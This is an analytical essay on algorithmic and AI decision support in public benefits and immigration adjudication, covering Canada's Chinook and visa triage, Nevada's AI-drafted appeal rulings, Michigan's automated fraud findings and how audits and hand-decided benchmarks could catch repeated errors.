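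Justice Battista refused both requests. He found that, apart from the officer's working notes, the spreadsheets only reorganised information from the main case system. A Chinook manual compares these notes to a "post-it note", and he held that an officer's passing thoughts were "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all". Chinook can also display risk indicators, which are warnings based on patterns IRCC has detected in past applications. The file contained none, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. The argument that Chinook had fettered her discretion was speculative.

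The court judges a decision by its stated reasons partly because of *Vavilov*, a 2019 ruling in which the Supreme Court of Canada described reasons as the main way decision-makers show that their decisions are reasonable. This approach also protects applicants. In *Safarian*, the government's lawyer offered a better argument at the hearing, that the engineer's duties after the MBA looked almost the same as his current ones. Justice Grammond would not consider it as support for the refusal because the officer had not mentioned it. Similarly, if the final reasons justify a decision, a judge cannot overturn it because of thoughts the officer abandoned. The approach is also practical, since reviews would become unworkable if judges had to examine every note an officer made.

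This approach suited Mehrara, who could win by comparing her study plan with the refusal. It is less useful to an applicant whose refusal looks adequately reasoned even though the tool hid something from the officer. Cen and colleagues object that by treating Chinook as an organisational tool, the court made the way Chinook presents evidence irrelevant. Applicants can't get the records without first showing that the tool affected the decision, which they need the records to show.

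Justice Battista partly anticipated this, writing that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that Chinook's records might matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators. He also held that if an officer's reasons omit important evidence, a court can infer that the officer overlooked it. That helps applicants who can't access the tool, as long as the omission is visible in the reasons.

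The litigation shows that a system can make refusals faster to write without making them fuller. It cannot show whether Chinook made reasons worse, because people who sue are not a representative sample and the cases include no comparison with officers who worked without it. A weak stock sentence may be easy to challenge in court, as Frémont hoped, but an applicant who wins gets a new decision by another officer, who may have the same sentences to choose from.

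### Scores without reasons

A predictive score comes without written reasons, so if the pay-cut claim arrived with a score showing an 80% chance that it was invalid, the deputy would have to write every reason. A reviewer could check what the deputy wrote about colleagues and the employer's finances, but could not tell whether the score had changed the decision. For a reviewer to judge that, the agency would at least have to record the score and when the deputy saw it.

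Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, makes the deeper objection that learning algorithms conflict with the principle that agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria. These algorithms find correlations, which may have no intelligible connection with the question being decided. Bell imagines one that links truck accidents to drivers' credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. Even if the prediction were accurate, the agency could not tell a driver what was wrong with his driving, and he might work on his credit score instead.

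Bell also distinguishes predictions from findings about the past. Suppose someone's screensaver is blue 90% of the time, and a case depends on whether it was blue at 9:33 last night. If a witness saw the screen, it would be odd to rely on the percentage. Whether this worker objected to this pay cut is the same kind of question.

Bell relies on *Allentown Mack*, a US Supreme Court case about an employer that doubted whether its workers still supported their union. The labour board said its test was "reasonable doubt", but in practice it made employers prove that the union had lost its majority. The Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. Bell argues that this happens whenever an algorithm replaces the legal test with its own correlations.

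The argument is convincing where a score is used to settle a past fact, but weaker where the law requires a prediction, such as whether a disability claimant could find work. It also applies to human adjudicators, since the labour board departed from its own standard without any algorithm, and a deputy who dislikes people who quit their jobs can do the same and hide it with well-written reasons. But a claimant can at least ask the deputy's superiors to check the findings against the Act, while a decision based on a correlation may contain no finding to check.

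### Drafts by a language model

A language model can write the reasons that a score lacks. For the pay-cut claim, it could write two pages on the Act, the payroll and the employer's finances. These pages may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation, and they are not the deputy's reasoning. The deputy has to check each finding and decide whether the conclusion follows. A reviewer can compare the draft with the file, but cannot assume that the deputy has done so.

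The main worry is that adjudicators who are given a fluent draft lose the discipline of writing their own reasons. Writing them from scratch forces an adjudicator to choose which facts matter, and sometimes shows that the intended conclusion can't be justified. Someone editing a draft tends to check the sentences already there and can miss what they leave out, as the Dutch officials did with their sanction drafts.

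Defenders of drafting tools can reply that many human reasons are already templates. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (Trecroce, 2025) describes frequent boilerplate and inadequate reasons in refusals of study permits, work permits and visitor visas. The officer who gave Khosravi three stock sentences had not had the discipline of writing about her hotel. A model's draft could at least have covered the hotel, and Khosravi could then have corrected any mistake.

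The reply is sound on informing the applicant, but it does not restore the lost discipline. Tailored drafts also create a problem for review that templates do not. In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista wrote that the presence or absence of an analysis of the evidence is enough to establish whether the officer considered it. Stock sentences visibly fail that test. A draft that discussed the hotel in detail could pass even if the officer had read neither the study plan nor the draft. Language models could therefore make refusals both fuller and harder to challenge, whereas Frémont expected fuller reasons to be easier to challenge.

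Canadian courts could distinguish Chinook from a language model that drafts reasons. Justice Battista relied on evidence that Chinook, in its current form, does not rework or characterise the evidence, whereas a model that drafts reasons does both. An applicant could argue that the draft and the officer's edits belong in the record, because without them the court cannot tell how much of the analysis is the officer's.

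### Nevada's appeal rulings

Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals drafts reasons of this kind. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that the state would not train its own model. Before writing, the tool retrieves passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. This should reduce invented law, but the model could still misapply the right passage. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) cites research in which comparable models gave incorrect or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures are old and do not come from Nevada's tool.

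According to a summary of The Nevada Independent's reporting, the state's August 2024 contract required a 90% success rate, and two state workers check each draft before a referee signs it. How success is measured matters because a draft can reach the right outcome and still cite the wrong provision, which would leave the losing party arguing against a reason that does not support the ruling.

If the referee disagrees with a draft, the document is revised and the agency investigates what happened, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive*. The investigations could reveal recurring faults, but they could also discourage referees from disagreeing if the extra work falls on them.

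The referee has to add a judgement about the witnesses. Suppose the employer testifies that it warned the worker about the pay cut at a meeting, and the worker denies the meeting took place. The referee heard both of them over Zoom, but the model has only a transcript. Bell doubts that learning algorithms are suited to resolving conflicting accounts of past events. If the draft follows the employer's account, the referee should consider whether that matches what they heard, and record their reasons.

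A mistake on such a point is hard to correct later because, according to Fordham IPLJ, a Nevada district court cannot substitute its judgement for the referee's. That deference makes less sense if the referee approved a model's account of the testimony instead of weighing the testimony.

Nevada officials expect an AI tool to draft a ruling in five minutes that can take a referee several hours to write. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reports a critic's warning that the state will save this time only if the review is very cursory. This is a little overstated, because referees spend some of those hours searching transcripts and copying out provisions, which does little to test the reasoning. The remaining time gives a referee a chance to notice that the ruling doesn't work.

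The project costs $2.6 million in total, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million by March 2026, according to the Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column from the same year, describes the tool as already rolled out and complains that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that it wrote their ruling. Nevada does not appear to have published results from live appeals. The state could compare drafts with signed rulings to see which findings referees change and whether later appeals overturn the unedited rulings more often.

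### Checking a human draft

The US Social Security Administration's Insight program checks a disability decision after an adjudicator has drafted it and flags possible errors. Bell's examples include a citation to a regulation that does not exist and a mistake in applying the vocational grid, a 1978 table that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether enough jobs exist for someone of the claimant's age, education and physical capacity. If a judge's findings lead to "disabled" in the grid but the draft concludes the opposite, the judge can correct the draft before the claimant receives the decision.

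Adjudicators who use Insight still have to work out their reasons before the software comments on them. Reviewers therefore get reasons that a person wrote, with fewer formal errors if the flags work. The software is less useful for questions that call for judgment. A decision can cite real regulations and match the grid but still be wrong about how much pain the claimant is in. Adjudicators might also learn to write decisions that avoid flags.

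The agency uses Insight's results to look for common errors, judges whose decisions are out of line with their colleagues', and policies that need clarifying. Bell described the program in 2021 but gave no figures on whether it had reduced errors. The agency was still using AI for such checks in 2026, according to Magesh and colleagues. In Nevada, referees could likewise write their rulings first, and the state's tool could then compare them with the transcript and the law.

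### Making refusals easier to understand

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could make government decisions easier for outsiders to understand by explaining technical material in plain language and identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion. Courts and the public could then question a large record with little effort, rather than just confirm that a paper trail exists. Caputo's main examples come from regulation, such as an air-quality rule that attracted 700,000 comments, but the argument extends to decisions on individual claims.

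For the pay-cut claim, a model could explain in plain language that the refusal depends on colleagues having taken the same cut, and that payroll records could show they had not. This is close to what Frémont hoped for, and it works because the refusal contains a reason. A model could also have helped Mehrara see that the officer had ignored what she wrote when asking about her business. But if she had asked it why the officer doubted her ties to Iran, its answer could only have been a guess, and she might have spent her appeal answering a reason the officer never had.

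Caputo also proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and successive versions. A similar file on Chinook would have answered some of Mehrara's questions without exposing the officer's private notes. Another proposal is that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their systems. This fits less well with giving reasons for individual decisions, because even if an audit found that 95% of a tool's drafts were sound, an applicant would still need to know whether hers was among the other 5%.

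Canada has tried a simpler remedy. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* states that the department has sent officers' decision notes with most temporary residence refusals since 29 July 2025 and with most permanent residence refusals since 26 May 2026. In The PIE News' *Canada* (2025), Philipp Reichert of the University of British Columbia welcomed the change but called early examples "disappointingly brief and surface-level". The department may remove parts of a note to protect sensitive information. It advises applicants who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have a note, so that the court can request the complete version.

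## Consistency, repeated errors and review

Written reasons let someone check one decision, but they don't show whether the next claimant with the same facts got the same answer. An agency is consistent if it treats like cases alike, and accurate if its decisions are right under the law. High accuracy brings consistency, because two adjudicators who both decide a claim correctly will agree. But an agency can be consistent without being accurate, as an office would be if it refused every pay-cut claim, including those from people entitled to benefits.

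### How much adjudicators differ

The best evidence on consistency comes from American disability benefits, because the Social Security Administration assigns appeals at random to the judges within an office. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, compared the judges' award rates for 2018. In one region, one judge awarded benefits in 8% of cases and another in 98%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Some of the gap might reflect differences in claimants between offices, but GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, adjusted for such factors and still estimated that the chance of an award in a typical case could differ by up to 46 percentage points between judges.

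The examiners who make initial determinations also vary in how often they approve claims. In testimony to Congress reported in ThinkAdvisor's *RAND Analyst* (2012), the economist Nicole Maestas said that, after adjustment for factors such as the applicant's age and health problem, about 15% of examiners approved claims at a rate at least six points above the average, and about 5% were more than 12 points above it. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) estimated that for 23% of applicants, the choice of examiner could decide whether they got into the programme.

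Judges with the same award rate can also disagree about which claims to award. If two judges each award half their cases and both were given the same hundred claims, they might not award the same fifty.

In *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, Garcia-Gomez (2023) concludes that rule-based evaluation can reduce the variation in awards but not eliminate it. Software that applies rules probably has the same limit, because someone still has to judge the facts that go into it.

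No published study appears to show that decision support narrowed the spread among benefit adjudicators. *Social Security Disability*, a conference paper on the same analysis as the audit office's report of that name, reports that the spread among disability judges shrank by five points between 2007 and 2015. Officials credited quality checks and training. The agency's Insight program, which flags possible errors in draft decisions, reached hearing offices only in 2017.

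Another of the agency's tools grouped similar appeals so that an adjudicator could work through them one after another. The agency reported 7% higher productivity and 12.5% fewer errors. However, Engstrom and Ho point out that more motivated staff may have produced the gains, because managers chose whether their branch took part and adjudicators chose whether to use Insight. Neither result measures how much adjudicators differ from one another.

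A narrower spread in adjudicators' decisions would also be ambiguous. Engstrom and Ho warn that adjudicators with heavy caseloads may simply ratify predictions, which would look like a solution to inconsistency. The old differences could also reappear if some judges were more willing than others to depart from a draft. An agency could test for this by sending the same claims to many adjudicators, some with the tool and some without, and checking whether the tool moved their decisions closer to those of an expert panel or only closer to each other.

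### Scattered and repeated errors

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and adjudicators working without software get 5% of them wrong, independently of one another. They make 5,000 mistakes a year, scattered across every kind of claimant.

The agency then introduces an expert system with one fault. Under Colorado's Act, losing overtime pay doesn't count as a reduction unless the employer had guaranteed the overtime, but the coder left out that exception. Suppose 2% of claims, or 2,000, come from workers who lost guaranteed overtime and are entitled to benefits. If the adjudicators accept every recommendation, the agency wrongly refuses all of these claims.

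| | Adjudicators alone | With the faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 2,000 workers with guaranteed overtime | 100 | 2,000 |
| Errors among the other 98,000 claimants | 4,900 | 0 |
| All errors | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |

The agency could truthfully report that overall accuracy had improved. But the risk of a wrong decision has risen from 5% to 100% for workers with guaranteed overtime, whom the exception was meant to protect.

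Adjudicators who follow the system repeat its error in decisions that look independent. If 50 deputies share the work, each signs about 40 of the 2,000 wrong refusals, and a manager comparing their award rates finds no outlier. A colleague who checks a refusal by running the facts through the same program will agree with it. If the deputies catch 30% of the errors, as in the earlier example of joint accuracy, 1,400 workers are still wrongly refused. The agency also becomes inconsistent, because a worker's benefits depend on whether the deputy handling the claim noticed the guarantee.

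A second tool might not be an independent check on the first. All four language-model platforms that Afane and colleagues tested tended to decide claims even when facts were missing, so one could easily approve another's premature decision.

### What appeals and file checks find

Appeals are a poor way to find scattered errors, mainly because most people don't appeal. In Michigan's review of its unemployment fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, for example, appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, while in another 62,784 the person had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). Appeals thus accounted for about 7% of these cases.

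At that rate, the 5,000 scattered mistakes would lead to fewer than 350 appeals, because claimants don't appeal mistakes in their favour. Each successful appeal would correct one decision without helping the agency find the other mistakes.

The 2,000 repeated errors would lead to about 140 appeals on the same point. Any one of them could expose the fault, as Frémont hoped. But a hearing officer may see only a deputy who overlooked a guarantee, correct the mistake and move on to the next case. The pattern becomes visible when someone sorts the successful appeals by reason. Engstrom and Ho describe another obstacle in American law. A court that finds a disability refusal improper reverses that refusal, so claimants have difficulty challenging a fault in the tool. They propose letting claimants ask for the tool to be repaired.

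A random check of finished files doesn't depend on anyone complaining. If the system's error affects 2% of files, a check of 300 has about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰) of including at least one affected file. On average it would include six, and there is a 94% chance of at least three, which is enough to suggest a pattern.

The same check on unaided adjudicators would find more mistakes, about 15, but each might have a different cause. The agency could correct those decisions and estimate its error rate. Finding the six overtime cases, by contrast, would let it correct the program and search its records for the rest of the 2,000.

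This works only if the reviewer recognises the error, so the reviewer has to decide each file from the Act without relying on the program's answer. Rare conditions also need bigger samples. If guaranteed overtime came up in one claim in a thousand, a sample of 300 files would have only a 26% chance of including a case, and the agency would need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance. It would do better to draw extra files from unusual groups of claimants.

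### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's system, known as MiDAS, made automated fraud decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. A federal court described how it worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020). The program compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, it divided the quarter's wages equally among 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the program would show earnings of $500 in each of those eight weeks.

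The program then sent a questionnaire. People who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did people who ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for thinking they were entitled to benefits, even if they also denied giving false information on purpose. Penalties could reach four times the overpayment.

The state later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The 93% error rate often quoted for Michigan comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud.

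The extent of full automation is disputed. The state attributed 64% of the reviewed cases to the computer, but the court recorded an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of the determinations might have been automatic. Staff could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, so the share probably depends on which stages had to be automated for a case to count.

### What a reviewer would have needed

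The 44% reversal rate shows that adding a person was not enough to prevent frequent errors. The rate was lower than the computer's, but the agency did not choose cases for investigation at random, so the investigators may not have caused the difference. Staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the program, so they reached the same result from the same answers.

To stop a false finding, a reviewer would have needed the worker's actual weekly earnings, or permission to drop the case without them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports an interim count of 6,872 reversals by May 2017, out of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of those reversals, and so for about a third of all the findings reviewed. Even during the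 review, the agency often struggled to get a weekly breakdown from employers.

Reviewers also had to interpret weekly figures with some care. Northern Express (2025) describes a part-time worker who was paid every two weeks. She reported half of each payment for each week, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The mismatch led to a fraud finding, and she needed a year and a half to clear herself. A reviewer who added the two weeks together would probably have seen why the figures differed.

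The reviewer would also have needed to hear from the claimant. Emails about the questionnaire did not mention fraud, and the agency kept posting letters to addresses where earlier letters had been returned undelivered. In the interim count, 15% of the reversals happened because staff reached the claimant and learned something new.

In May 2014 a human examiner reviewed Patti Jo Cahoo's file and opened a fraud case, and the program posted the questionnaire to her online account. Because she did not respond, a year later she received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. The examiner's review did not protect her from a rule that treated a failure to respond as intent to defraud.

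Automation can also reduce staff's freedom to disagree. A contractor had recommended it partly to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance might have exposed the problem. A later ruling, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), recounts testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit. He said he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and nobody had listened.

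No single reviewer could see the totals across cases. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The director switched off the automatic fraud decisions around August, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. With a monthly count of the reasons for reversals, someone with her authority could have acted earlier.

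### Audits and independent appeals

Auditors check the rule base for the source of repeated errors. They compare each coded rule with the provision it implements, then run pairs of test claims that differ in one fact. To test for the overtime fault, an auditor would invent two workers, only one of whom had a guarantee. If the program refused both claims, the auditor would have found the mistake before it harmed any claimant.

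In Michigan, reading the logic trees would have been enough to find the error, since a branch that leads from an unanswered form to intentional fraud is clearly wrong. Geskey's experience suggests that the auditor also needs the power to stop a system. However, an audit of the rules would miss omitted steps like those in the Dutch sanctions.

An auditor can check a language model only by running test claims through it, and an update can make the old results useless. Caputo proposes that any update that in effect amends the rule a system applies should have to go through the process for amending a rule. Such updates would be hard to spot, because a new version of a model can change its answers on a point that nobody meant to change, so it is safer to repeat the tests after every update.

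Frémont expected automatic first decisions to force a manual appeal, but nothing requires a manual appeal when the first decision is made with decision support. The hearing officer may use the same tool as the deputy, or start from the tool's summary. Nevada has placed its tool at the appeal stage, so if the state adopted a similar one for initial determinations, the same error could affect a claimant's case at both stages. For an appeal to be independent, the officer would have to reach at least a provisional view from the evidence before seeing any system's output.

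The agency should also record why appeals succeed, since the success rate alone is hard to interpret. Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. But hearings often bring out facts the agency never had, so a reversal does not necessarily mean that the first adjudicator, or the software, made a mistake given the information on file at the time.

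### Deciding some claims by hand

Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking. Before an agency starts using a tool, it sets aside a random share of incoming cases for adjudicators to decide without it, then compares the results with those of cases decided with it. Random selection solves the problem with the Social Security figures, because motivated staff can no longer choose their own group. The comparison could reveal a bias against some group of claimants, or show that adjudicators defer to the tool too much. Deciding the set-aside cases would also keep staff in practice at working unaided.

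The comparison needs many cases to detect a fault. In the overtime example, the faulty program would lower the agency's award rate by about two percentage points if nothing else changed. If the agency normally awards 60% of claims and 1,000 are decided by hand, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points between the groups, enough to hide the fault. With 5,000 decided by hand, chance could produce a gap of only about 1.4 points.

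The benchmark would be much more sensitive if the agency also ran the program on the hand-decided claims, without showing anyone the output, and compared the two answers for each claim. In 300 claims, the two would disagree about 20 times. The adjudicator would be wrong in roughly 15 of these cases and the program in about six, all of them involving guaranteed overtime. Someone would have to review the disagreements, because the hand-made decisions cannot be assumed correct. Engstrom and Ho themselves quote Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, who held that mass adjudication has no objective external standard of accuracy.

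If the same deputies work in both groups, a deputy who has learned from the program that lost overtime never counts may refuse those workers by hand as well, and the benchmark would then show no difference. A separate team would avoid this, at some cost. The benchmark also has to continue for as long as the tool is in use. Britain's full check of asylum summaries ended with the pilot, and a check like that cannot catch a fault introduced by a later version of the model.

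Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will do this voluntarily, because agencies have more reason to publicise a tool's successes than to look for its failures. They suggest that Congress or the president could require it, or that courts could find it arbitrary for an agency to adopt a tool without such evidence. They prefer this approach to an oversight board, which would have little basis for its judgements without this kind of data.

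### Can repeated decisions freeze the law?

Frémont linked his fear that the law could freeze to the question of whether a system's decisions would count as precedents.

In the expert systems he had in mind, each decision probably would not reinforce the next. A hand-written rule base does not learn from its own output, so its overtime rule is the same after 100,000 claims as on the first day. The law can still stop developing because fewer people decide differently. The lack of warning in *Rulon* mattered only because the argument about it reached a court. If every deputy accepted recommendations that ignored warnings, and few workers appealed, that argument might never reach one.

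Predictive scores can reinforce themselves, as Frémont feared. Engstrom and Ho describe this in policing, where a model directs officers to a neighbourhood, the resulting arrests become new training data, and the model directs officers there again regardless of the crime rate. A benefits score could reinforce itself too if the agency retrained it on decisions adjudicators made by following it.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), by contrast, argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that when an error comes to light, one shared algorithm may be easier to fix than many people are to retrain. Restoring the overtime exception would correct about 2,000 recommendations a year, whereas no single instruction to staff would prevent 5,000 unrelated mistakes.

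Correcting an automated system works well for later cases once somebody knows about the error, although a mistaken correction would reach those cases just as quickly. It doesn't help the people already refused. Michigan could end its automatic fraud findings with one instruction, but by then they had run for 22 months. The review of old cases took until August 2017, and a court didn't approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

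Deciding some claims by hand would also help prevent freezing, because it keeps producing decisions that the system did not shape. If deputies working by hand began to find pay cuts unreasonable because workers had no warning, and deputies using the tool never did, the agency would have a reason to reconsider the rule and real cases to start from.

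## Caseloads, skills and the division of work

Decision support can affect which files adjudicators see, how long they spend on each and what they learn, even if it never changes the outcome of a particular file. These changes partly determine whether an agency that sets aside some claims for unaided adjudicators still has people who can decide them.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to sort applications for visitor visas. It started in 2018 with applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it announced that it was extending the system to all applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). The system is separate from Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that applicants have challenged in court.

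Each application raises two issues, eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility concerns the conditions for the visa, such as whether the visitor will leave at the end of the stay. Admissibility includes security and criminality checks.

The software sorts applications in two stages, according to Bellissimo's *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions* (2022), an immigration lawyer's brief to a parliamentary committee. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out complex applications, which go straight to an officer. A model then sorts the rest into low, medium and high complexity.

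The model is a decision tree, which divides applications by a series of either-or conditions. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on documents released under access-to-information law, describes how IRCC built the version for China. Analysts supplied past applications and their outcomes, and the software tried millions of combinations of characteristics to find those that were reliably associated with approval or refusal. IRCC keeps the real rules confidential, but a hypothetical path might select applicants who had held a Canadian visa in the past ten years, then those with a steady job, leaving a group that officers had nearly always approved.

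If an application falls in the low tier, the system approves its eligibility and an officer checks only admissibility. For the other tiers, an officer assesses both. An officer makes the final decision in every case, and can reopen an eligibility finding if something in the file casts doubt on it. The system cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. According to *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024), IRCC bans tools that automate refusals and tools whose results nobody can explain.

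Two official documents describe the system. One is an impact assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian agencies must complete before using such tools, and the other is a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses both. The assessment put the system at the second of four impact levels. The reviewers called the method "excellent, simple and clear" but recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The review dates from 2018, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) notes that the review does not cover everything in Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions.

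Both documents leave out a lot. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer. Das and colleagues found little detail on which characteristics the model uses, how it separates the tiers or how the sorting affects outcomes. The assessment refers to bias testing for gender but has little on nationality or wealth. Much of the supporting material is not public. The peer review mainly evaluated the modelling, not what officers did with the sorted files.

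Das and colleagues also studied posts from five Reddit forums in which applicants tried to work out the criteria. One poster asked why a friend had been refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover even though he had C$1,500 for the stay. The researchers suggest that this guesswork may lead people to tailor or misrepresent their circumstances, which would give officers more to verify. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and only about 5% of the posts fell into the groups specific to visitor visas.

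IRCC responded that its tools do not make or alter decisions, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. For visitor visas, the tools do not make the final decision, but they can determine eligibility. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* also lists a tool that fully automates final approval of some electronic travel authorisations.

### Whether the tier changes the reading

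An officer who knows that the software put a file in the high tier might look for reasons to refuse it. Meurrens Law raises this possibility but offers no evidence for it.

According to the impact assessment, officers deciding visitor visas do not see the rules or receive information about the system's analysis. They can still tell something about a file's tier, because low-tier files arrive with eligibility already approved. An officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the system did not approve it, but not whether the file is in the medium or high tier.

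IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for its work permit tool describes a spreadsheet that shows officers the triage result alongside key facts from the application. The department trains officers not to let the result influence them, and the user manual states that the triage groups give no guidance on risk. But the assessment also lists known admissibility concerns among the sorting criteria, so an officer could reasonably conclude that the group carries some information about risk.

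If the officer responds by spending longer on a complex file, triage is working as intended. The danger is that the officer will read the same evidence more sceptically. A bank statement that would have been enough in a routine file might then seem inadequate.

No published material on Canada's system measures whether this happens. Approval rates for each tier are available up to January 2020, but they cannot show whether it does, because the model sorts applications partly by how likely officers are to approve them. Lower approval rates in the high tier would be expected even if officers ignored the tier.

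IRCC runs one relevant check. Its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) states that a percentage of the applications chosen for automatic approval go to officers for full review instead. This can reveal approvals that were too generous, but not unfair refusals in the higher tiers. Even a refusal during the check is ambiguous, because the tool may have been too lenient or the officer may have assumed that a file needing full review had something wrong with it.

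Outside researchers have had trouble studying officers directly. Nalbandian (2021) contacted 198 people at IRCC and Canada's immigration tribunal for *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*. Of these, 89% did not agree to an interview, many because they feared sharing confidential information.

Triage could also affect officers who know nothing about the tiers, because it changes the mix of files. If 800 of 1,000 applicants deserve a visa and the system clears 500 of those 800, only 300 of the remaining 500 applicants deserve one. An officer who decides only the remaining files should approve 60% of them, compared with 80% before. After a year of such files, the officer might come to expect weak applications. A manager who compared the two approval rates might wrongly conclude that the officer had become stricter.

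### Where the saved time goes

The change in mix also affects how many files an officer can decide. If half of an officer's files are routine and take 10 minutes each, and the other half are complex and take 30, the officer can decide 24 in eight hours. If software takes over the routine files, the officer can decide only 16 in the same time. A manager who kept the target at 24 would cut the time for each complex file from 30 minutes to 20, even though the software was supposed to free up time for those files.

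IRCC reports that officers can assess the eligibility of non-complex visitor applications 87% faster with the system. This figure covers only one step in the easiest files. If it means 87% less time, a ten-minute assessment would take a little over one minute. Beyond this reported result, the department expects officers to have more time for assessing applications and making decisions. For work permits, it also expected officers to be free to focus on other cases, and did not expect major effects on staff numbers or roles.

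In the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, officials reported spending more of the saved time on activity plans and appeals. Two smaller Swedish municipalities, known by the pseudonyms Västerby and Sydstad, made different choices, which 17 managers and staff described in interviews in 2021.

Västerby used the time its software saved to raise caseloads. The software proposed decisions on social assistance, and caseworkers mostly no longer met applicants. One caseworker put the load at 150 to 170 households per caseworker, compared with perhaps 30 in other municipalities. This fivefold difference is a poor measure of the software's effect, because job coaches had taken over the meetings and a customer service line handled most of the calls. The municipality employed fewer caseworkers and more coaches than before. New applicants were meant to see a coach within a day, whereas some had previously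 waited weeks. Some caseworkers who wanted more contact with clients had left.

The municipality of Sydstad wanted its caseworkers to spend more time with clients and set a target of 30% of their working hours. But its software only copied applications into the case system, and one caseworker thought it had made no difference by itself. Most of the time saved came from no longer asking every applicant for all their documents, which the municipality could have done without software. Managers then expected caseworkers to use the saved time to meet every client once a month. Caseworkers objected that some clients needed less contact and that nobody had explained what the meetings were for.

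The interviews did not measure hours or include clients, so they cannot show whether either arrangement led to better decisions. They are still consistent with an argument by Michael Lipsky, the political scientist who popularised the term "street-level bureaucracy". He thought that managers forced to choose between serving more people and serving them better would tend to choose volume, because quality is hard to measure. Västerby could count applications and Sydstad could count meetings, but neither could easily count refusals that a caseworker had considered more carefully.

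Lupita Svensson's earlier interviews in other Swedish municipalities led to similar findings. *Automatisering* (2019) reports that automation could make social assistance more efficient and let agencies move resources elsewhere, but that it risked eroding social work itself.

Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals is a more recent case, but as of 2026 the only evidence was officials' forecast that a ruling would take about half an hour instead of several hours. The total time per appeal would fall by a smaller proportion, because a referee still has to hold the hearing. If a hearing takes one hour, cutting the ruling from three hours to half an hour would let a referee complete 26 appeals in a 40-hour week instead of ten.

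Claimants would get an answer much sooner, which matters to people without wages. But the referee would have to assess the witnesses in 26 hearings a week instead of ten. If Nevada wanted referees to spend some of the time saved on harder appeals, it would have to set a lower target than the tool made possible. The British asylum pilots at least recorded time savings on real cases.

### Learning the job with a tool

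Officials learn much of their law by using it. A deputy who has to work out which questions a pay cut raises will look up the rule, ask a colleague, make mistakes and gradually remember the answer. If a program supplies the questions, the deputy can finish the claim without doing any of this. Critics of decision support fear that officials who rely on it will know less law and so be worse at noticing when the program is wrong.

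An agency might not notice the decline, because the change in joint accuracy can look small. In the earlier example of a tool that was right 90% of the time, adjudicators corrected 30% of its errors and joint accuracy was 88.5%. If their successors corrected only 15%, joint accuracy would fall to 87%, which would mean 15 more wrong decisions in every 1,000 claims.

Triage may add to the problem by removing the easy files. A new visa officer who handles mostly complex applications gets less practice with ordinary ones, and so has less to compare the unusual ones with.

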